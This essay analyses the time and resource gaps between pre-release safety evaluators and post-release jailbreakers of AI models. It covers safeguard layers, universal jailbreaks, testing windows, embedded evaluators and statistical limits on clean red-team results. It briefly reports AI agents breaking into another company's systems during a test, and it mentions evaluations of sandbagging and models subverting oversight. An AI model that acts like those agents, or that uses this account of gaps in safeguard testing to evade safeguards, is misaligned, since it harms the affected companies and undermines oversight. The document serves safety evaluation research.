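# Time, resource and scale asymmetries between attackers and pre-deployment evaluators of AI models

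## Safeguards, jailbreaks and the people who test them

Before an AI company releases a new model, a small team tries to get it to help with dangerous tasks, such as carrying out a cyberattack or making a biological weapon. The team has a fixed staff and perhaps a few weeks. After release, anyone who can open an account can try the same thing for as long as the company offers the model. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* that protections can become less effective after release because many more people are looking for ways past them, and some share what they find.

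The models at issue are closed-weight, meaning the developer keeps the model's parameters and users reach it only through an app or a programming interface. Every request therefore passes through systems the developer controls, where it can add safeguards. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop misuse, from training the model to refuse to banning an account. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards. Pre-deployment evaluators look for jailbreaks before release. Some work for the developer, others for contractors or government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Red-teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's consent, to find its weaknesses.

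### One request through the layers

In the example system that Clymer and colleagues describe, a user's request for a model's help with one step of a biological attack can fail at five points. The large developers run broadly similar systems.

The first safeguards apply to the account. Identity checks make it harder for a banned user to return under a new name. The model's behavior can also depend on the account. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that its GPT-6 Astra model refuses a broader range of risky cybersecurity requests from accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, exempts certain users from its classifiers after vetting them by hand.

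Next, an input classifier reads the request. A classifier is a smaller AI system that blocks requests or answers it judges harmful. Developers can set it to be overcautious. Anthropic's post *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" for its Claude Fable 5 model, a band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block anyway so that fewer harmful ones get through. When a request falls in that band, the user gets a notice and an older, less capable model answers instead.

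If the request passes, the model may refuse because the developer has trained it to. If the model answers, an output classifier reads the request and the answer together and can still block the answer.

The last layer of safeguards, offline monitoring, reviews past conversations. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) notes that the company's offline monitors can be more accurate than its live classifiers because they have more time and computing power. They cannot stop an answer that the user already has, but they can show the developer that a jailbreak exists. In Clymer and colleagues' example, repeated suspicious requests lead to a suspension and then a ban, a human reviewer reports the worst cases to the authorities, and the developer retrains the model and classifiers every 24 hours on newly found jailbreaks.

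How much a tester's result means depends on which of these layers the tester faced. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the model refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is progress in one layer, the model's own refusals. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the jailbreak tests it reports were run on the model without its production safeguards, so they cover "only" one layer of the protection. A real user would also have to get past the classifiers, and the refusal rate doesn't measure how many of the remaining 8.5% of requests would.

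Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first input and output classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% on an unguarded model to 4.4%. The 4.4% figure covers the live safeguards together but excludes account bans and later review.

Account bans are awkward to include in a test because a red team that keeps losing its accounts spends less time looking for jailbreaks, and its results become erratic. Clymer and colleagues propose leaving the accounts open in the main test, telling testers when they would have lost one, and adding a time penalty to their score. The penalty is based on how long a separate team takes to get around the identity checks. Patching is also awkward to include, because a tester who finds a working jailbreak in the morning could run the whole list of harmful questions through it before the nightly retraining, whereas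 a real attacker can only use a few answers a day. To address this, they propose retraining after a set number of successful questions or after 24 hours, whichever comes first.

Test results can also become outdated when a safeguard changes. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes moving the boundary of the company's biology classifiers after launch so that they block far fewer harmless requests. Testers' findings about the old boundary do not automatically apply to the new one.

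### Capability tests and safeguard tests

This section is about safeguard tests, which measure how hard it is to reach a model's dangerous capabilities with its safeguards on. They are easy to confuse with capability tests, which measure what the model can do with its safeguards off, because experts ask the model for dangerous things in both.

OpenAI's Astra model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI says its published capability results reflect the access it gives to approved defenders, not the default version of the product. The score is therefore evidence of what an attacker would gain by defeating the safeguards, but not of how long that would take.

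*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Google DeepMind researchers, describes two arguments a developer can make for releasing a model. The first is that the model is unable to do a particular harm, and capability tests are enough to support this. If the model does have the dangerous capability, the developer has to argue from red-teaming that the safeguards are strong enough. The researchers think that red-teaming can already measure how difficult a dangerous capability is to reach, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research.

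Clymer and colleagues sketch one way to make that connection. Experts first write a representative set of harmful requests. Each member of the red team then tries to get them answered, and a grader scores every answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model with no safeguards). The result is a curve for each tester that shows how many requests the tester got answered for a given amount of time spent on evasion. The developer feeds these curves into a model of attackers' behaviour, whose central equation is:

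p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here r is the number of harmful requests an attacker has had answered, Q is the number of answers the attacker could use per day with an unprotected model, and E(r) is the total time spent evading safeguards to get r answers. The functions p_pre and p_post give the attacker's chance of success after a given time, without and with safeguards respectively. Suppose a project needs 200 answers and the attacker can use ten a day. With an unprotected model, the work takes 20 days. If evasion takes another 40 days, the attacker has the same chance of success on day 60 as on day 20 without safeguards.

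This risk model assumes that safeguards only delay attackers. They prevent harm when attackers give up, so the developer also needs to estimate how long attackers are willing to persist. Expected yearly harm is the number of attempts per year, times the damage from a successful attempt, times the chance of success averaged over attackers' different levels of persistence. Subtracting the harm expected if the AI model had not been released gives the uplift, which is the help the AI model gives attackers beyond what they already had.

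Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and say that some of its assumptions are false, though a developer can choose cautious values. The model is useful here mainly because it makes explicit the quantity that a safeguard test tries to estimate, E(r). That estimate comes from a handful of people.

### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Jailbreaks vary widely in how much they unblock. Some only unblock answers within the safety margin, which were probably harmless anyway. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one behaviour and little else. A universal jailbreak is a single reusable technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain.

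There is no agreed threshold for how many questions a jailbreak must work on to count as universal. Clymer and colleagues require a procedure, automatic or trivial to carry out by hand, that rewrites any question so that the model answers as it would with no restrictions. Anthropic's 2025 definition is looser and covers systematic prompting strategies that reliably get past both the model and its classifiers. In practice, each test sets its own threshold, so two reports of a universal jailbreak can describe quite different results.

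Universal jailbreaks are more worrying than narrow ones because serious harm usually takes many steps, and an attacker with a narrow jailbreak gets stuck after one answer. Biosecurity experts consulted by Anthropic said that AI models would add to the risk of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons mostly by helping with long processes that require repeated interactions. Anthropic therefore did not design these protections to block single, commonly available facts.

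In the equation above, narrow jailbreaks make E(r) rise with every new kind of question, because each kind needs a fresh search. A universal jailbreak takes a lot of effort to find, but E(r) is almost flat afterwards. If the finder publishes it, the next user doesn't have to search at all. Publication fits poorly with the basic model's assumption that attempts at harm are independent, since one published technique helps every attacker at once. Clymer and colleagues deal with this in a separate simulation, where a universal jailbreak appears on a chosen date and the safeguards stop working altogether. With their illustrative numbers, risk takes three months to pass the acceptable level, but different numbers could give a much shorter time.

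The range of questions a jailbreak works on is an incomplete measure of its danger. Anthropic's red-teaming found that some jailbreaks make the model markedly less capable, and a jailbreak that works on every question is of little use to an attacker if it ruins the answers. Narrow jailbreaks can also be severe. Anthropic's draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks allows a higher rating for a narrow or unreliable technique if a single output is dangerous enough, such as a hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software. Clymer and colleagues concede that their approach is difficult to justify where a few requests can cause significant harm. The focus on universal jailbreaks is therefore better suited to biological weapons than to cyberattacks. It also leaves out decomposition, in which an attacker splits a harmful task into parts that each look harmless, because this may not require a jailbreak.

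### The kinds of attacker

Attackers differ in time, money, skill and the number of accounts they can use. Anthropic's draft scale divides skill into expertise in the harmful domain and expertise in manipulating language models, and a person can have a lot of one and none of the other.

A curious user has an evening, one account and no budget, and usually means no harm. A skilled hobbyist may spend months on jailbreaking and be very good at it while knowing little about biology or hacking. Neither is likely to carry out an attack, but both matter because they find techniques and share them.

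A criminal group can use money in place of other resources, paying for extra accounts, borrowed identities and jailbreaks that someone else discovered. Evaluators cannot legally imitate all of this, so Clymer and colleagues propose that experts estimate how illegal methods affect the time it takes to recover from a ban. They also suggest that developers buy jailbreaks on black markets whenever the price falls to what an amateur attacker might pay.

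State teams have the most resources, including their own scientists and hackers, so a model may add least to what they can already do. Anthropic used similar reasoning when it decided which groups its 2025 security standard should protect against. It included criminal hackers, terrorist organisations and corporate spies, but excluded state programmes that specifically target the company because it expected testing to show that the model did not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. That list concerns theft of the model's parameters, so it is only a rough guide to who might misuse the model through an ordinary account.

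Safeguard tests tend to be designed around a weaker attacker. Anthropic's protections against weapons misuse focus on people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree. Clymer and colleagues model a "novice" with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks on the attempt. They argue in part that red team members are, on average, more competent than individual novices. This is plausible as a comparison between individuals, but a novice who downloads a jailbreak draws on the skill of whoever found it, and that person may be more skilled than anyone on the red team.

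Evaluators can compensate for these disadvantages. The DeepMind researchers recommend giving the red team advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or more lenient classifiers, because a real attacker might put in much more effort. Clymer and colleagues let testers answer the easiest questions first and tell them how each answer scored, which no real attacker would know. They also want the red team to keep working after release, with permission to search the internet for jailbreaks and money to buy them.

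Such help does not guarantee that a short test covers enough ground. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, reviewed six red-teaming exercises on early chatbots and other language models. In some of them, testers with limited time kept returning to the areas where harmful answers came easily and left harder ones unexplored. Feffer and colleagues suggest that anyone planning such an exercise ask whether it has a time limit and whether the testers' resources realistically match the adversary's. For a closed-weight model, the comparison looks roughly like this:

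| | Evaluators before release | Attackers after release |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A fixed window | As long as the model is available |
| People | A selected team | Anyone who can get access, including people who only publish what they find |
| Accounts | Supplied by the developer, sometimes with bans suspended | Their own, bought or shared, and at risk of bans |
| Access | Sometimes the model with layers removed, plus details of the safeguards | The released product with its safeguards on, plus any jailbreaks in circulation |
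| Rules | The law and the terms of the test | Whatever they choose to respect |
| Success | A threshold set in advance, such as a share of test questions answered | Enough correct help for one purpose, with nobody to confirm that it is correct |

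## The time, staff and access evaluators have before release

Where the dates are public, outside evaluators of the leading models of 2025 and early 2026 had between three working days and about four weeks before release. The fullest collection of dates is *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the Substack writer miclchen. Miclchen had Claude Opus 4.6 gather statements from evaluators' reports and system cards, the technical documents developers publish with a new model, then spot-checked and corrected the result. The collection ends in April 2026. It leaves out every model without a disclosed duration, so the typical window may be longer or shorter than the ones below.

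Most of the entries concern five outside bodies. METR is a nonprofit that measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own. Apollo Research looks for models that deceive or work against their developers, and SecureBio tests for biological knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies. A checkpoint is a version of a model saved during its development.

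| Model and release | Outside tester | Time the tester had | Version tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week for most of the work | Not given |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | An earlier checkpoint |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR | Not given |
| GPT-5, August 7, 2025 | METR | Three weeks of work, with first access on July 10 | Not given |
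| GPT-5, August 7, 2025 | Microsoft's AI red team | "Several weeks" | Several checkpoints |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 29, 2025 | AISI and Apollo | Less than a week each | An early snapshot (AISI) |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | An early checkpoint, then the final one |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 24, 2025 | AISI | 8 days | Not given |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 24, 2025 | CAISI | One week, with at least 2–3 days of red-teaming | Not given |
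| Claude Opus 4.6, February 5, 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | Not given |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 5, 2026 | CAISI | One week | Not given |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 5, 2026 | Apollo | Undisclosed, with a first checkpoint on January 24 | Two checkpoints |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Two pre-release checkpoints |

"Not given" means miclchen does not record the version, though the developer may have stated it elsewhere. The only Google model in the collection is Gemini 1.5 Pro from February 2024, which outside testers had for "a number of weeks".

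Miclchen warns that evaluators who get access to a model seven days before launch may not spend all seven days testing it, and that the version they test may differ meaningfully from the one released to the public.

Staffing is harder to establish than dates. The only headcount in the collected sources is from Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which assigned more than 70 experts to evaluating GPT-5. METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max describes the tasks and results in detail but does not give the number of people or hours involved. Without those figures, outsiders cannot convert a two-week window into search effort and compare it with attackers' effort.

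Much of the time in the table also went on capability tests. METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to assess whether OpenAI's models might soon automate AI research or survive on their own outside the company's control, and explicitly left out misuse. SecureBio ran its biology evaluations on GPT-5.5. Two efforts were closer to a search for jailbreaks: the days CAISI spent red-teaming Opus 4.5, and the two weeks a red team spent testing GPT-5 with prompt injection (hiding instructions in material the model reads). Outsiders therefore probably spent much less time trying to get past misuse safeguards than the windows suggest.

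### Reports of shorter testing at OpenAI

In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days. Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) notes that the story relied on eight people familiar with the matter and covered testing by both OpenAI's staff and outside groups. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reports that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023, and that a current tester called the change "reckless".

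When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities.

The sources were anonymous, but the public dates fit the main claim. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 about seven months before its launch. For GPT-4o, in 2024, outside red-teaming started about two and a half months before launch. METR later had seven days with GPT-4.5. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because OpenAI never said how long each GPT-4 tester had access.

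Since that story, the length of testing windows has varied. METR got about three weeks each with o3 and GPT-5 and two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, while SecureBio got eight days with GPT-5.5. Anthropic has also given evaluators short windows. AISI had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 and, less than three months later, three working days with Opus 4.6.

### What uses up a window

METR published a dated log of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a version of GPT-5.1 for programming. METR received an early checkpoint on November 4, 2025. The next day it got access to a version that showed the model's reasoning and sent OpenAI a list of questions about how it had trained and used the model. METR received a newer checkpoint on November 7. OpenAI answered the most critical questions on November 10 and confirmed on November 11 that the newer checkpoint was final.

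On November 12, OpenAI told METR that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that METR should ideally rerun its evaluations. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later. The results in the published report come from after the bug notice, except where it refers to the early checkpoint. Eight of the first ten days therefore produced few final measurements, though they presumably helped METR prepare.

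METR could not finish a like-for-like comparison to test whether the model would do better with different supporting software. It examined the model's visible reasoning in 81 transcripts for signs of deliberate underperformance, a sample it called very limited. It also relied on OpenAI's answers about training without verifying them. METR still judged that none of these limitations would change its conclusion of low risk, which is plausible because the model was only slightly better than its predecessor. A larger improvement would have given METR more to investigate in the same two weeks.

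Developing new tests takes longer than rerunning old ones. Apollo received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026, and a second on January 26, ten days before launch. It expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, and it declined to give a formal assessment. The system card includes the fact that Apollo looked at the model, but no finding from Apollo in either direction.

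Evaluators may also have to test unfinished safeguards. OpenAI's testers of GPT-4o worked with snapshots "at different stages of training and safety mitigation maturity". A tester can measure a model's abilities reasonably well on a late checkpoint, but an attack on an unfinished classifier, whether or not it succeeds, tests only that version and not the final one.

Fixes also take time. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes the process in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) as testing, then fixes, then more testing before the developer decides on a release. If the release date does not move, a serious finding in the second week, such as a jailbreak that the developer can patch, leaves less time to check whether the fix works.

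The developer also needs time to read the results. METR received access to GPT-5 four weeks before its August 7 release and gave OpenAI preliminary results on August 1. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report before publication. METR understood the review as a check for confidential material and says it did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information.

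Money may be less of an obstacle than access, at least for METR. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments over six months. More staff can run more tests in parallel, but they cannot start testing a final checkpoint until the developer provides it.

### What the EU Code of Practice asks for

The closest thing to an official minimum evaluation time is in the safety chapter of Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the European Commission released in July 2025. As miclchen quotes it, Appendix 3.4 describes "at least 20 business days" as appropriate for "most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". Systemic risks are the large-scale harms that the EU's AI Act associates with the most capable models.

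The word "most" leaves room for risks and methods that need less time, or more, and "appropriate" is weaker than a rule that every evaluation must last that long. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, uses the same figure but describes 20 business days as "often necessary" when evaluators assess "substantially novel systems".

In the table, only GPT-5 could have met the benchmark of 20 business days, or four working weeks. There were exactly 20 weekdays from METR's first access up to the day before release, but METR's evaluation took three weeks, and miclchen could not establish whether its access lasted until launch. SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5, six of them weekdays. AISI had three working days with Opus 4.6, or 15% of the benchmark, seven months after the Code came out. Given the qualifications, a short outside window is not by itself a breach, but a gap this large is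 hard to explain by the word "most".

Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test their models, with two exemptions, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki. A developer is exempt if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the Code, or that it was unable to appoint a suitably qualified evaluator. The first exemption could matter a great deal if developers apply it to the frequent, incremental releases that now make up much of their output. *European Union publishes its General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports earlier discussions about removing the requirement for external evaluators, but it remained in the final text.

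The Code does not bind developers that haven't signed it. In a statement on a Future of Life Institute website, the chairs who led the drafting call it a voluntary tool and one way to meet part of a developer's duties under the AI Act. The Act is law, so developers that don't sign the Code must meet those duties by other means. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the safety chapter may shape expectations outside Europe because it is the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test their models.

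### Embedded evaluators

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated. They had two days on site at first, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The team had so much material to review that it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which it described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

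In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the developer with access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. Both companies also signed a voluntary White House accord that month, which includes a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator.

Apollo argued for the change in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint shortly before release, and Apollo argues that this could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do damage inside the company long before customers get it, and much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use. These arguments are strong for models that act against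 their developers' wishes, but they apply less well to misuse by customers, who attack the released model with its safeguards on. To test for misuse, evaluators would gain more from a long period with the finished product than from a view of its training.

Control over publication was the main dispute that autumn. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that both companies were still seeking strict control over publications as late as October 5, according to two people familiar with the talks. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. A delay before publication is easier to defend, at least for jailbreaks.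 The principles OpenAI issued in September include time to fix what assessors find before it is published, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026).

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that METR had started work with employee-like access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute in public.

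Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio started in that tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

METR published its first embedded assessment on November 5. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. Readers therefore know what METR concluded but can check only part of its reasoning.

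OpenAI named four partners on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table sets them beside Anthropic's.

| Developer | Evaluator | Staff and time | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Six people, length not given | Risk assessments, starting with AI's effect on research speed |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | Not given | Review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter |
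| Anthropic | Faculty, part of Accenture | Not given | Model evaluations and adversarial testing, terms still in development |
| OpenAI | Apollo | Six people, four months | Whether models try to subvert their training or oversight |
| OpenAI | METR | Not given | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Six weeks from early December | Quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests |
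| OpenAI | Goodfire | Not given | Analysis of models' internal workings during training |

Apollo's four months, announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), are far longer than any window in the first table, but the access is narrower than Altman's promise suggested. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so its public findings will cover only models that are already released.

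Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff OpenAI has not approved in advance. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots as a voluntary step with credible partners but concludes that they don't meet Altman's commitment, which is hard to dispute on the published terms.

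Evaluators' independence is a separate concern at Anthropic. Tom's Guide reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for Faculty's work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developer they assess.

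By late November 2026, METR had published one embedded assessment at Anthropic, and OpenAI had agreed terms for its pilots, with Transluce's due to start in December. Few of these projects would measure how long an outsider with an ordinary account needs to find a jailbreak. OpenAI says its first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards "during training and internal use". Faculty's adversarial testing at Anthropic may come closer to measuring this, but neither company has said how many people will do it or for how long.

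## What a test that finds no jailbreak can show

The number of testers and the hours they work matter most when they find nothing. A red team that finds a universal jailbreak has shown that one exists, and its search time is a rough guide to how long it will take to find another. Finding none is only evidence that jailbreaks are rarer than some limit, which depends mostly on how long the team searched.

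### A constant chance per hour

The simplest way to work out that limit is to assume that every hour of search has the same small chance, r, of producing a universal jailbreak, whoever is searching and whatever they have already tried. (This r is a rate per hour, whereas in Clymer and colleagues' equation the letter stood for a number of answered requests.) The chance that one hour passes without a find is 1 − r. The chance of n such hours in a row is (1 − r)^n, which for small r is almost exactly:

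P(no find in n hours) = exp(−rn)

Over the same n hours, the average number of finds is rn.

A clean test puts an upper limit on r, because a high r would make a clean test unlikely. By convention, the limit is the value of r at which a clean test has a 5% chance. Setting exp(−rn) = 0.05 gives rn = ln 20, which is about 3, so the 95% upper bound on r is about 3/n. Medical statisticians use this "rule of three" for side effects. If none of the 1,500 patients in a trial has a particular reaction, they can be 95% confident that it affects fewer than 1 patient in 500.

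Suppose the true rate is one universal jailbreak per 10,000 hours of searching. A red team that searches for 1,000 hours will find none about 90% of the time, because exp(−0.1) is 0.905. After release, attackers who search for a combined 100,000 hours can expect to find ten, with about a 1 in 22,000 chance of finding none. A red team can therefore do its job well and still find no jailbreak in a model that attackers will break repeatedly.

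The red team doesn't know the true rate. 1,000 hours of testing without finding a jailbreak are not enough on their own to exclude a rate of 0.003 per hour, or one jailbreak every 333 hours.

| Hours of clean testing | Highest rate the test cannot exclude | Finds in 100,000 hours of attack at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | One per 33 hours | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | One per 333 hours | 300 |
| 10,000 | One per 3,333 hours | 30 |
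| 100,000 | One per 33,333 hours | 3 |

Five people working full time need five weeks to do 1,000 hours of searching. AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 and would have needed about 42 people to do the same amount in that time.

Testing for somewhat longer would not help much. Suppose a developer wants to be 95% confident that attackers have at most a 5% chance of finding a jailbreak in A hours. Then rA has to be below about 0.051. A clean test of n hours only limits r to 3/n, so n has to be about 58 times A. For 100,000 hours of attack, the developer would need nearly six million hours of clean testing. No developer can hire enough people for that, so a claim that attackers will fail has to rest partly on other evidence.

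### How much a clean test should change beliefs

A test that finds no jailbreak can still be informative. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) measures how informative it is by comparing how likely the result would be if the safeguards were weak with how likely it would be if they were strong. Kaur works at the research lab of APIsec, a security company.

In the constant-rate model, suppose weak safeguards fail on average once every 333 hours and strong ones once every 10,000. The chance that a 1,000-hour test finds no jailbreak is 5% with the weak safeguards and 90% with the strong ones, so finding none favours the strong ones by about 18 to 1. If the two possible rates are instead one jailbreak per 10,000 hours and one per 20,000, the chances are 90% and 95%, so finding none is hardly any evidence of which rate is right. A 1,000-hour test can therefore expose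 weak safeguards but cannot distinguish good ones from ones that are twice as good.

Kaur gets similar results for benchmarks, which are fixed lists of test prompts. A clean run on 520 prompts, meaning one with no harmful answers, favours a harmful-answer rate of 0.5% over 1% by about 14 to 1, but favours 0.05% over 0.1% by only 1.3 to 1. Even with 100,000 prompts, a clean run cannot double the odds that a developer has halved the rate if the original rate was below roughly 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur compared eight existing test suites against limits of this kind and found them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

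A skilled red team can provide much stronger evidence than a list of prompts. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a team would break weak safeguards 90% of the time and strong ones 10% of the time. One failed attempt by that team favours the strong safeguards by 9 to 1. A benchmark testing for a harm rate of 0.1% would need about 4,400 prompts to provide equally strong evidence. If the team would instead break strong safeguards 85% of the time, its failure favours them by only 1.5 to 1. To interpret a team's failure, the developer therefore needs to know how the team does against safeguards of different strengths, not just that it had a high success rate against earlier models. For example, the developer could have the team attack a deliberately weakened version first.

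### The first find

The average number of jailbreaks that attackers find is a poor guide to harm because each one can be copied. The 100,000 hours of attack in the example might come from 5,000 people who each spend 20 hours. Each person has about a 0.2% chance of success, so nearly all fail, and someone who looked only at individuals would conclude that the safeguards work. But the group would find ten jailbreaks on average, and if just one were published, all 5,000 people could use it.

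The time until someone finds a jailbreak and shares it publicly therefore matters most. Many finders won't share it, because they will report it to the developer or keep it for themselves. If one find in ten becomes public, the expected number of public jailbreaks from the group is one, and the chance of at least one is 63%.

### Anderson's argument about bugs

Evaluators who search much harder than any attacker, and fix whatever they find, can still miss the flaw that an attacker finds. The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson gave an example in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). He imagined that Microsoft's Windows 2000 had 1,000,000 bugs and that a tester would take 1,000,000,000 hours on average to find any particular one. Paddy, who wants to break into an army computer, has a day job and can test for 1,000 hours a year. Brian, who defends the computer, has the source code,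 dozens of PhDs and 10,000,000 hours of testing a year. Paddy can break in with a single bug unless Brian has already found that same bug.

According to Anderson, Paddy finds one bug in the first year and Brian finds 100,000, which gives Brian a 10% chance of having found Paddy's. Brian's numbers don't follow from Anderson's assumptions. If there are a million bugs and each takes an average of a billion hours to find, testers find one bug every 1,000 hours. Paddy does find about one a year, but Brian's 10,000,000 hours yield about 10,000 bugs, or 1% of the total, so he has only a 1% chance of having found Paddy's. He would need 100,000,000 hours to find 100,000. By overstating Brian's chance, the error makes Anderson's argument look weaker than it is.

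Anderson also writes that Brian will find Paddy's bug after ten years, by which time Paddy will have found nine more. But with the hours Anderson gives, Brian's chance of having found any particular bug after ten years is only 9.5%. With ten times as many hours, that chance is 63%, and the chance that he has found all ten of Paddy's bugs is about 1%.

Anderson considered three ways out. The first is that perhaps only 1% of the bugs matter for security. Paddy then needs about 100 helpers, or people to swap information with, but their combined 100,000 hours are still only 1% of Brian's. The second is that a single fix may remove many bugs. The third is to make the security-critical part of the system so small that testers can find every bug in it.

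For AI models, the second is the most promising, because a developer who retrains a classifier on one jailbreak may block many similar ones. The third is harder to apply to a system that accepts almost any text as input.

How well the argument applies to jailbreaks depends on how many different ones there are, which nobody knows. Anderson's conclusion holds only if there are a very large number of separate flaws. If Windows had only ten bugs, each taking 10,000 hours to find, Paddy would still find about one a year, but Brian would find and fix all ten almost immediately. A developer that keeps receiving reports of the same few jailbreaks is probably closer to the ten-bug case, while one that receives a new kind every time is closer to Anderson's.

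### Where the assumptions fail

Real searches differ from the constant-rate model in several ways, and they don't all push the risk in the same direction.

Differences in skill can make a clean test stronger or weaker evidence. If an expert tester achieves in one hour what an ordinary attacker achieves in ten, then 1,000 clean hours count as 10,000, and the bound per attacker hour falls from 0.003 to 0.0003. A clean test is weaker evidence when the talent for finding jailbreaks is rare. If 1 person in 100 finds a jailbreak every hour on average and the other 99 never find any, the average rate across everyone is 0.01 per hour, more than three times the bound from a clean 1,000-hour test. Yet a team of ten people picked at random has a 90% chance of including no one with the talent, and such a team would find nothing however long it worked. A group of 5,000 attackers would include about 50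 people with the talent. Developers can reduce this problem by recruiting people who have broken other models, though in this example adding testers would help far more than having the same team work longer.

Testers also repeat one another's work. If half of a team's 1,000 hours go to ideas that a colleague has already tried, only 500 hours count and the bound doubles to 0.006. Attackers duplicate effort too, probably a great deal, so 100,000 hours will produce fewer different jailbreaks.

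But when attackers learn from one another, they find jailbreaks at a rising rate. If the rate climbs steadily from one jailbreak per 10,000 hours to three per 10,000 over the 100,000 hours, attackers can expect to find 20 instead of ten. A pre-release test cannot measure this increase because the shared knowledge does not exist yet.

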